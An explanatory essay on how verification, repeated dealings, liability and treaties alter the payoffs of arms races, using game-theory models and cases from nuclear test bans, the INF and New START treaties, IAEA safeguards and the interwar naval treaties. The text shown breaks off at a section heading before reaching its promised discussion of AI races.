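# How verification, repetition, liability and treaties have changed strategic incentives, and what carries over to AI races

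## Games, payoffs and four ways to change them

In March 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence on extending the railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Russia might build its own line there. Nicholson weighed three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build and waste their money because the railways cancel each other out. Russia building alone was by far the worst for Britain, so he favoured building.

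The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, noticed a fourth outcome that Nicholson never mentioned, in which neither side builds. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, starts by listing all four outcomes. Its simplest models describe rivals who each gain by going first or cutting a corner, but who all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Arms races are the standard example, and the competition to develop advanced AI may be another. Inspections, repeated dealings, courts and treaties each act on a different part of the rivals' payoffs. They have sometimes changed what rivals stand to gain, and sometimes failed to.

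### The payoff matrix and the prisoner's dilemma

A payoff matrix is a table showing what each player gets from each combination of choices. Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each choose between restraint and racing before seeing the other's choice.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

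T is the payoff for cheating on a cooperator (5), R for mutual restraint (3), P for mutual racing (1) and S for being cheated (0). Defecting means racing, cheating or cutting corners when restraint is the cooperative choice.

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. A player who switched to restraint alone would fall from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by switching alone, and this game has only one. A promise of restraint from B would not help, because even if A believed it, A would still prefer 5 to 3.

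This is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor questions two suspects separately. If neither confesses, each serves a year for a minor offence. If both confess, each serves three. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves five. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) gives a further condition that theorists usually add, that R should exceed the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. The payoffs used here meet this condition, since R is 3 and the average of T and S is 2.5. In a single play only the order of the payoffs matters, but their sizes also matter when chance or repeated play is involved.

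### Stag hunt and deadlock

If T falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, each player does best by matching the other. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by racing. If B races, A still does better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. It is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if they all keep to their posts around the stag but go hungry if one runs off after a hare.

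Both players most prefer mutual restraint, but restraint is the riskier choice. With these numbers, A should restrain only if it puts the chance of B's restraint above one half; at exactly one half, both choices are worth 1.5 on average. In a version from *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by the legal scholar Richard McAdams (2008), hunting the stag is worth 4 if the other hunter joins and nothing otherwise, while the safe choice is always worth 3. A hunter therefore needs to be more than 75% sure that the other will join. Doubt also reinforces itself because, as Jervis observes, a hunter who voices a suspicion gives the others a reason to expect him to leave, and so a reason to leave first.

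Writers easily confuse the two games. McAdams searched a database of law journals in 2008 and found 3,051 documents that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma and 121 that mentioned the stag hunt or its other name, the assurance game. Several authors had got the prisoners' story wrong. In a 1989 opinion, the American appeals judge Frank Easterbrook described a version in which both prisoners go free if both keep silent, and one who confesses gets a year in jail. With those payoffs, each prisoner does best to keep silent if the other does, so the game is a stag hunt.

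In a deadlock, at least one player prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. If R and P in the matrix are swapped, so that mutual restraint yields 1 and mutual racing 3, both sides race and are content with the result. They have no bargain for inspectors to protect. From outside, a deadlock looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides race in either game. Mistaking one game for another can be disastrous. Jervis argues that British governments of the 1930s, with the First World War in mind, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances who would settle if reassured.

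The founders of modern arms control had to argue that the United States and the Soviet Union were not in a deadlock. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based their definition of the field on that claim in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), and Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints the definition. They wrote that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. None of this requires trust, and in an essay for *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of Daedalus, Schelling suggested that open distrust might even help, because pretending to trust each other would keep both sides from seeing clearly what they had in common.

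Nicholson argued for the railway by comparing only P and S. If Russia built, Britain was better off building too, which is true in all three games. Whether the two empires could have gained from a bargain depended on how he ranked the outcome he left out, in which neither built. If a British line was worth its cost only as a response to a Russian one, they were in a stag hunt and could both have saved the money by not building.

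### The security dilemma

Precautions can start a race. Jervis defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming honest neighbours. But Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that large could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended.

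Jervis thinks that the fear of being exploited, a low S in the matrix, drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding, but one that would be ruined has to act on the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and took small upheavals on the Continent calmly, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to supervise its neighbours' politics. Americans also disagreed about how vulnerable they were when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the country's margin of safety would survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead meant almost certain catastrophe.

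### Four mechanisms

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments, as inspectors do under some nuclear treaties. Repetition means that the same rivals deal with each other many times, so each can respond later to what the others do now. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one causes. A treaty is a binding agreement between states, and some treaties penalize states that do not join.

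| Mechanism | Part of the game it touches | Example with 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The chance of catching a cheat | Inspectors catch three cheats in four: T falls from 5 to 2 on average |
| Repetition | The number of rounds | Over ten rounds, steady restraint earns 30; cheating at the start earns 14 |
| Liability | The price of harm | Racing costs 3 in damages: T falls to 2 and P to −2 |
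| Treaty | The price of staying out | Members withhold trade worth 3: T falls to 2, P stays at 1 |

The verification example assumes that when cheating is detected, the victim learns of it in time to race as well, so both sides get 1. A cheat then gets 5 one time in four and 1 the other three times, an average of 2. Early warning also raises the victim's payoff, S, from 0 to an average of 0.75. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, and an easier one than before, because A should now restrain if it thinks the chance that B will restrain is above one in five. Jervis cautions that inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later.

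Repetition leaves the payoffs in each round unchanged but lets players respond to earlier cheating. Over ten rounds, a player who cheats in the first, and whose rival races from then on, collects 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14. If both players restrain throughout, each collects 30. This difference deters cheating only while neither side knows which round will be the last, because cheating in a known last round can't be punished later. Rivals can also create rounds on purpose. Jervis, following Schelling, recommends splitting one large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side sees how the other behaves before much is at stake.

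In the liability example, a side that races owes damages to outsiders harmed by the race, whether or not the other side races too. Each side now does better by restraining, getting 3 rather than 2 if the other restrains and 0 rather than −2 if the other races, so neither has to trust the other. McAdams says the prisoner's dilemma especially appeals to lawyers because a legal sanction can leave every player better off. But someone has to collect the damages, and courts that can seize a company's assets mostly have no such power over states.

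The treaty in the last row uses a penalty of the same size but has a weaker effect. Its members punish outsiders by withholding trade, so if no state joins, there is no penalty and mutual racing still has a payoff of 1. The resulting payoffs are exactly those of the first stag hunt. Such a treaty can be stable once enough states have joined, but it may never reach that point.

These figures are for illustration. No government knows its own payoffs to the nearest unit, let alone its rival's.

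### Payoffs, information and selection

A race can end when the payoffs change, when what the players know changes, or when they come to expect a different equilibrium. Jervis separates the first from the other two, though people often speak of all three as one thing. Cooperation becomes more likely when players gain more from mutual restraint, gain less from cheating, are harmed less by being cheated, or are harmed more by mutual racing. It also becomes more likely when each side expects more restraint from the other, even if no payoff changes.

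Better information helps only in some games. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even with proof that B will restrain, A still gets 5 for defecting and 3 for restraint. In a stag hunt, the same proof makes restraint A's best choice. It therefore matters which game the superpowers were playing, and the psychologist Scott Plous tried to find out. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed United States senators and a group standing in for the Soviet political elite. The answers fitted what Plous called a perceptual dilemma, in which both sides like mutual disarmament best but each wrongly believes that the other would rather arm alone. In a second article under the same title, Plous (1987) had experimental subjects play either a perceptual dilemma or a true prisoner's dilemma. Conciliatory first moves drew significantly more cooperation in the perceptual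 dilemma.

The experiment is good evidence that the distinction matters, but little evidence of which game Washington and Moscow were playing. The main evidence for that is the survey, but politicians had every reason to say they preferred peace, and stand-ins gave the Soviet answers. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, later accepted that the two governments' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma through much of the Cold War, but held that newer evidence pointed to a different game.

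Governments can also keep misreading each other even when they talk a great deal. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson telling senators in 1949 that the North Atlantic Treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that a nation feeling threatened by it was showing a guilty conscience. A government that reasons this way will take a frightened rival's protest as proof of hostile plans.

Equilibrium selection is a separate problem because a stag hunt has two equilibria, and players who know all the payoffs can still end up in the worse one. McAdams stresses that payoffs alone do not predict the result in such games, because history and culture also affect what each player expects. A public statement with no penalty behind it can also affect expectations if it makes one outcome stand out. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*,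 McAdams and Nadler (2003) tried this in a laboratory game in which each player would give way if sure that the other would insist. They found that a third party's message could by itself influence how people played. Schelling expected focal points to matter for limits between enemies too. A total ban on nuclear tests, or a line at a coast or a parallel of latitude, has a better chance of holding than a carefully balanced formula, because both sides can find it without negotiating and can tell when someone violates it.

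One institution can make several of these changes at once. Inspection lets each side see what the other is doing, and it also lowers T by shortening the time in which a cheater profits. Repetition deters defection only if players can see what happened in the last round, which is why Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, pays attention to a state's ability to tell cooperation from defection.

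Of the four mechanisms, treaties overlap most with the others, because a treaty often sets them up. Louis Sohn, a Harvard professor of international law, sketched a disarmament treaty of this kind in Daedalus in 1960. An international organisation would watch for violations. A tribunal could fine the individuals and companies responsible and collect from their property abroad. A state that refused to correct its violations would have its assets frozen and its trade cut off. Sohn doubted that economic sanctions would move a superpower, so for that case he relied on repetition, by writing into the treaty the threat that the other parties would cancel it and rearm.

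It can also work without a written agreement. When Schelling wrote his essay, Washington and Moscow had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything or having the right to inspect each other. He thought this was partly because each side expected the other to resume testing if it did so itself. Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) notes that Schelling and Halperin counted tacit arrangements as arms control, along with negotiated ones.

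## Verification in nuclear arms control

The informal moratorium on nuclear testing ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. By then, diplomats had spent almost three years in Geneva negotiating a treaty to ban tests, and much of the argument was about how much inspection each side would have to allow. A short calculation shows what the necessary amount of inspection depends on.

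### How likely detection has to be

Suppose B is keeping an agreement and A is thinking of breaking it in secret. If B finds out in time, B races too and A ends up with P. If not, A gets T. Let p be the chance that B finds out in time. Cheating is then worth pP + (1 − p)T on average, restraint is worth R, and restraint pays at least as well when

p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2 divided by 4, or one half, so inspectors could miss four violations in ten and still deter cheating. A bigger temptation raises the threshold: if a successful cheat gained 21 instead of 5, inspectors would have to catch nine in ten. Punishment lowers it, so if sanctions left a caught cheat 4 points worse off than the race alone would, a one in four chance of detection would be enough.

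An agreement that only just meets the threshold is fragile, because A will restrain itself only if it is certain that B will too. If inspectors catch 60% of violations, A must think B is more than 50% likely to restrain itself, compared with 20% when inspectors catch 75%.

Detection in this sense requires someone to find evidence of a violation, to find it within the response window (the time in which the victim can still respond before the violator gains from it), and to persuade a government to act. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 80% and 75%, p is only 48% and cheating is worthwhile.

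False alarms also make honesty less rewarding. If B wrongly accuses an honest A one time in ten, and each false accusation starts a race, restraint is worth only 2.8 on average and the threshold rises to 55%.

### Choosing when to look

Inspectors rarely have the staff or the permission to look everywhere all the time, and a cheat will plan around their inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, study this contest as an inspection game, a model in which an inspectorate with limited resources faces an operator who may gain by breaking the rules. They think Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, probably published the first inspection game in the open literature, in 1962. His paper, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, gave the inspector a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods or events, such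 as the tremors that seismographs record under a test ban.

In the smallest case, an inspector can make one visit in two periods, and a violator, who can see when the visit happens, gains 1 if he gets away with a violation and loses 1 if caught. Under the formulas for games of this kind in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/3. The violator then gains 1/3 on average whether he violates at once or waits. If the inspector chose the period by tossing a fair coin, the violator could do better by waiting, because half the time he would see the visit used in the first period and could violate freely in the second. The inspector should therefore be slow to use the visit, since it deters violations while it remains available.

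Von Stengel also builds on a 1966 result by Michael Maschler. An inspector who publicly commits to a random schedule, for instance with a roulette wheel the other side can check, does better than one who keeps the odds private. The violator's best reply is to obey the rules while any visits remain and to cheat once the inspector has used them all.

Inspectors also need to detect violations while there is still time to respond. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected if the agreement is to meet its objectives. Suppose the critical time is three months, and a violation can start at the beginning of any quarter. Inspectors who visit at the end of two of the year's four quarters, picked at random, catch half of all violations in time, which just meets the threshold of one half. If the two dates are known in advance, they catch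 none, because the cheat picks another quarter. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) drops the fixed deadline and treats every extra day before detection as a gain for the cheat, which suits violations that build up gradually.

### Three inspections or seven

Seismographs outside the Soviet Union could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Western powers wanted the right to inspect sites in person. According to a chronology in Time, Moscow offered three on-site inspections in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies" into the country. Khrushchev later offered three a year again. Washington lowered its demand to ten and then to seven, as The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963, and the talks stalled at that point.

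Dresher's problem helps show how much the difference mattered. Suppose that seismographs record 50 unexplained tremors a year and that five of them are secret tests. Inspecting seven tremors chosen at random would catch at least one test 55% of the time, while inspecting three would do so only 28% of the time. With the payoffs in the running example, seven inspections would deter testing but three would not. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors from 50 to 25, with the five tests still among them, three inspections would catch at least one test 50% of the time, which is just enough to deter testing.

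These tremor counts are invented. The real inspection numbers, three and seven, owed less to calculation. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach those who want to verify limits on AI, Daley (2026) regards both as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. According to The Crimson, progress in seismology had already made the American demand look unwarranted. Washington worried about tests below five kilotons, which it believed the Soviet Union could conceal. More inspections do little to catch such tests, since inspectors need a recorded tremor to know where to go.

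In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, which the Western powers had long favoured as their second choice, according to the diplomatic history archive ADST (2016). The U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note* quotes a telegram from Moscow in which the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, reported that Khrushchev was ready to go ahead. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 5 August. According to the National Security Archive (2003), it dealt with fallout by banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, where each side could monitor the other from outside its territory. Underground testing continued for decades.

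A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because it doubted that distant seismographs could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. The Soviet Union had rejected all on-site inspection in 1961 as a cover for spying, but it now let American scientists work beside one of its bombs. They lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave them the yield without examining the device. Seismologists could also check their instruments against an explosion of known size. In 1990 the two governments agreed on rules for such measurements, and the cap came into force that December.

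### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but these missiles were smaller and travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night. So Soviet and American inspectors visited each other's missile bases.

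The negotiators combined several kinds of evidence. Each side handed over a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, which the other side's inspectors checked. The inspectors also watched missiles being burned, crushed or blown up, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. For 13 years each side could also make short-notice visits to places on the list: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 in all. Once inspectors in the country named a site, their hosts had nine hours to get them there.

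American inspectors lived beside the gate of a missile plant at Votkinsk in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors beside one at Magna, Utah. They were there to catch new missiles leaving the factory, which the other measures would have missed. Votkinsk still built a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. Inspectors could use a scanner to tell the two apart without learning the permitted missile's design.

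A total ban on missiles makes the evidence easier to interpret than a numerical limit does, because a single missile anywhere is a violation and nobody has to count. But it also requires inspectors to catch smaller violations. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) give the example of nuclear warheads, where a hidden weapon changes the balance of power more when the limit is zero than when it is a hundred.

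Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but its missile ban had no end date. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. It fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, these tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Washington publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied it and deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

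American intelligence detected this violation without inspectors in Russia. But five years passed between the public accusation and the American withdrawal, and Russia used that time to put the missile into service. The weak step in the deterrence condition was the response. American officials also had a reason to leave that was unrelated to the cheating, since the treaty barred the United States from building missiles that China was free to build.

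### New START

The two countries' longer-range weapons came under a separate series of treaties. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so each side's total could be calculated by counting its missiles. New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted those actually on each missile. Inspectors at a base therefore chose one missile to check, and the host country opened it with the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight elsewhere. Together they made 328 before the inspections stopped.

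On-site inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. For the treaty's last three years, neither side could check those numbers at close range. Satellites still showed silos and submarines, but not how many warheads were inside a missile.

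New START expired on 5 February 2026. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report for the Russian state news site Vesti, recalls that Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that would include China. Just after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Mamrov quotes the Russian envoy in Geneva as saying that the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons. The envoy had an interest in blaming Washington, but he conceded that it was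 not yet talking of a direct increase in warheads. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks should have started "yesterday".

On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association saw one possible opening in Xi's published remarks, which left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate.

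New START ended for reasons other than bad inspection. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the war in Ukraine and American doubts about the size of the US arsenal given China's build-up. As China built more weapons, a limit shared only with Russia became less valuable to Washington. China has little reason to accept a cap while its arsenal is so much smaller. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. If one of the three countries prefers racing to any limit the others would accept, the game is a deadlock, and better inspection will not help.

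### Nuclear material and the IAEA

Most states that could build nuclear weapons have promised in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to do so, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep this promise. Its inspections, known as safeguards, track nuclear material through reactors, fuel plants and stores. Their objective, according to a 1972 IAEA document quoted by Avenhaus and Krieger, is the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" to weapons or unknown purposes, and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

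The agency has put numbers on both terms. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Whether detection is timely depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Avenhaus and Krieger put this between seven days for plutonium metal and a year for low-enriched uranium. These conversion times are response windows, and inspectors cannot always work within them. The agency aims to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium within one month, by which time a well-prepared state could have finished converting the metal.

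Inspectors rely mainly on accounting. They compare the amount of material recorded in the operator's books with the amount they measure in the plant, and check whether measurement error could explain any difference. In a plant that handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error can reach 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. If inspectors raise the alarm at smaller differences, they will accuse honest operators more often, but if they wait for larger ones, a thief can avoid detection by taking small amounts over time.

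Iraq evaded nuclear material accounting by using uranium it had not declared. Before 1991 inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. Meanwhile Iraq was building secret plants at Tarmiya and elsewhere to enrich the undeclared uranium. It chose this route because inspectors were likely to detect the diversion of declared material but had almost no chance of finding anything else. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make a bomb from the declared fuel within months. The Gulf War cut this short, and inspectors learned how far Iraq had got only after its defeat.

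*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) lists the perceived failures in Iraq and North Korea among the challenges that had dominated work on inspection since 1985. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must also report their uranium mines, fuel research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can request access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take samples of dust, which may retain traces of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone. The protocol binds only states that agree to it, and even those states do not have to let inspectors go anywhere at any time.

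### The transparency-security trade-off

States seldom agree to inspections, which is odd if inspections can make cheating unattractive and arms are expensive. Coe and Vaynman offer the following explanation.

1. Arming costs both sides, so some agreement to arm less would leave both better off.
2. A state that can gain by arming will keep the agreement only if its rival is likely enough to notice a violation.
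3. States can make themselves easy to watch. Inspectors with full access would catch any cheat.
4. Access also reveals other things, such as where a base is weak, how good the permitted weapons are, or how to reach the ruler.
5. If the access needed to reassure one side gives it secrets worth exploiting, the other side will refuse, and there is no agreement.

The second premise is their version of the deterrence condition. With the letters slightly changed to suit the ones in use here, a state will keep an agreement if

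δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλN − k

The state pays k to try to arm and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it fails, its rival notices the attempt with probability τ. G is the total gain from the agreement, which the state stands to lose by cheating, N is how much better off it would be armed than punished, and δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. A higher τ makes an agreement easier. A higher N makes it harder, as does a higher λ when N is large. A state with advanced nuclear technology therefore needs closer monitoring than one that would have to start from nothing.

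The third premise leads to a surprising result. Coe and Vaynman show that if access revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could look harder. In an appendix, they show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

With the running payoffs, the fourth and fifth premises add an upper limit on access. The lower limit is p = 0.5, because inspectors have to catch at least half of all violations. But what they learn could tempt their own government to break the agreement openly and race, which normally yields 1. Suppose that full access would give it secrets worth 3 in such a race, and partial access a proportionate share. The agreement yields 3, so it remains the better choice as long as the secrets are worth no more than 2, which allows any p from 0.5 to 0.67. If full access exposes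 secrets worth 6, p cannot safely rise above 0.33, so no level of inspection suits both sides.

How much inspectors learn beyond what they need to verify depends on where they have to look. A ban on producing fissile material mostly requires inspecting a few large plants. A ban on turning the material into weapons could require searching many military bases for work that looks like ordinary explosives testing. Inspection also reveals more in a closed state than in one whose newspapers already print much of what an inspector could learn.

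Iraq after 1991 is Coe and Vaynman's main case. The UN created an inspectorate, UNSCOM, to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq hid parts of its programmes for years, and the inspectors uncovered them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 1996 Iraq had suspended the programmes but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as proof that it was still hiding weapons.

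Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, think Iraq was mostly hiding Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. Saddam lived in palaces big enough to hold a weapons programme, and the Special Security Office, which had been responsible for concealing the weapons, also guarded him. Nearly all the visits Iraq blocked involved places of this kind, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

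The pattern of blocked visits is strong evidence, because a government hiding only weapons would have had no special reason to protect those sites after 1996. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That claim is harder to accept. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to be permanent. To show that enough inspection was possible, they cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country thoroughly after the invasion, but the group worked under an American occupation. Iraq also had reason to doubt that openness would bring any benefit, since Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that compliance on weapons would not be enough to lift sanctions. If restraint brings the same punishment as cheating, R is no better than P, and no detection rate can deter cheating.

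Britain similarly resisted inspection of its forces between the world wars, partly to hide their weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspectors would have found no violation, but they would have seen that Britain was less able to defend France than it had promised.

The INF Treaty tests the argument with the opposite case, in which both governments let inspectors in. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and Americans began to notice that the rule would let Soviet inspectors into American stealth and radar plants. The CIA recommended giving up on inspections. In the second round, the United States made a smaller request, which included permanent access to one production plant and the scanner at its gate. It accepted that the Soviet Union could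 hide some violations. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mainly protecting waste and incompetence.

All this fits the theory, especially the scanner, which raised the chance of detection without exposing much else. But Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was by what officials thought at the time, and officials who want an agreement are likely to find its risks acceptable. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to cut military spending, so a deal became more valuable to Moscow at the same time as its fear of inspectors fell. Negotiators were still arguing about inspections in the last stages of the talks, after they had settled which missiles to destroy, which favours Coe and Vaynman's reading.

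## Arms agreements with little or no inspection

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their battleships but gave none of them the right to visit another's shipyards. The treaty held for almost 15 years. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it from the start on an enormous scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors wide powers, yet Syria joined it and kept chemical weapons hidden for more than a decade.

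### The Washington Naval Treaty

The treaty (text at ibiblio) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The ratio between the three largest navies was 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, recounts that Japan insisted on keeping its battleship Mutsu. In exchange, the United States finished two ships that were over 90% complete, and Britain, which had none under construction, got to build two.

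Governments could count each other's battleships without inspectors. A battleship was about 200 metres long and took three years or more to build, in one of the few yards with a big enough slipway. Its guns and armour came from a handful of specialised factories. Naval attachés watched the yards, and commercial handbooks such as Jane's Fighting Ships listed every battleship afloat. The treaty also required each government to tell the others when it began a replacement and how large the ship would be. The chance of detecting a secret battleship was therefore close to one, far above the one half that deters cheating in the running example. A rival who spotted the ship on the slipway also had years to build ships in response.

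A ship's weight was harder to judge from outside. Japan and Italy both built cruisers well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. Britain discovered one violation by luck in 1936, when the Italian cruiser Gorizia stopped at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion and the dockyard could work out its true weight. But an extra thousand tons on a cruiser hardly changed the balance of power, and no government left the treaty over it.

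### Competition moves to cruisers

The treaty's omissions mattered more than the cheating. It capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but it limited other warships only in individual size, to 10,000 tons (Article XI, in a copy from the National Library of New Zealand), and in gun caliber, to 8 inches. Few cruisers of the time were that large, but the three big navies soon began building cruisers at both limits. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to cap the number of cruisers. Britain wanted many small ones to guard its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones.

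When a treaty limits one weapon and competition moves to another, the treaty's value depends on how good a substitute the second weapon is. Suppose two navies each spend $10 million a year on battleships that cancel each other out, and a treaty ends that spending. If each navy then spends $6 million on cruisers, which also cancel out, the treaty saves each of them $4 million. If cruisers were as useful as battleships, each navy would spend the full $10 million on them and save nothing.

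The London treaty of 1930 closed the gap for a time. It extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows, and capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Designers then looked for new gaps. The treaty had a separate, tighter cap for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, so Japan built the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and later replaced them with 8-inch guns. Warships under 600 tons were exempt, and Japan put so many weapons on torpedo boats of this size that one, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in 1934.

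Substitution can also speed up the development of a more dangerous technology. The Washington treaty let the United States and Japan each convert two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Japan's two, Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

### Why Japan left

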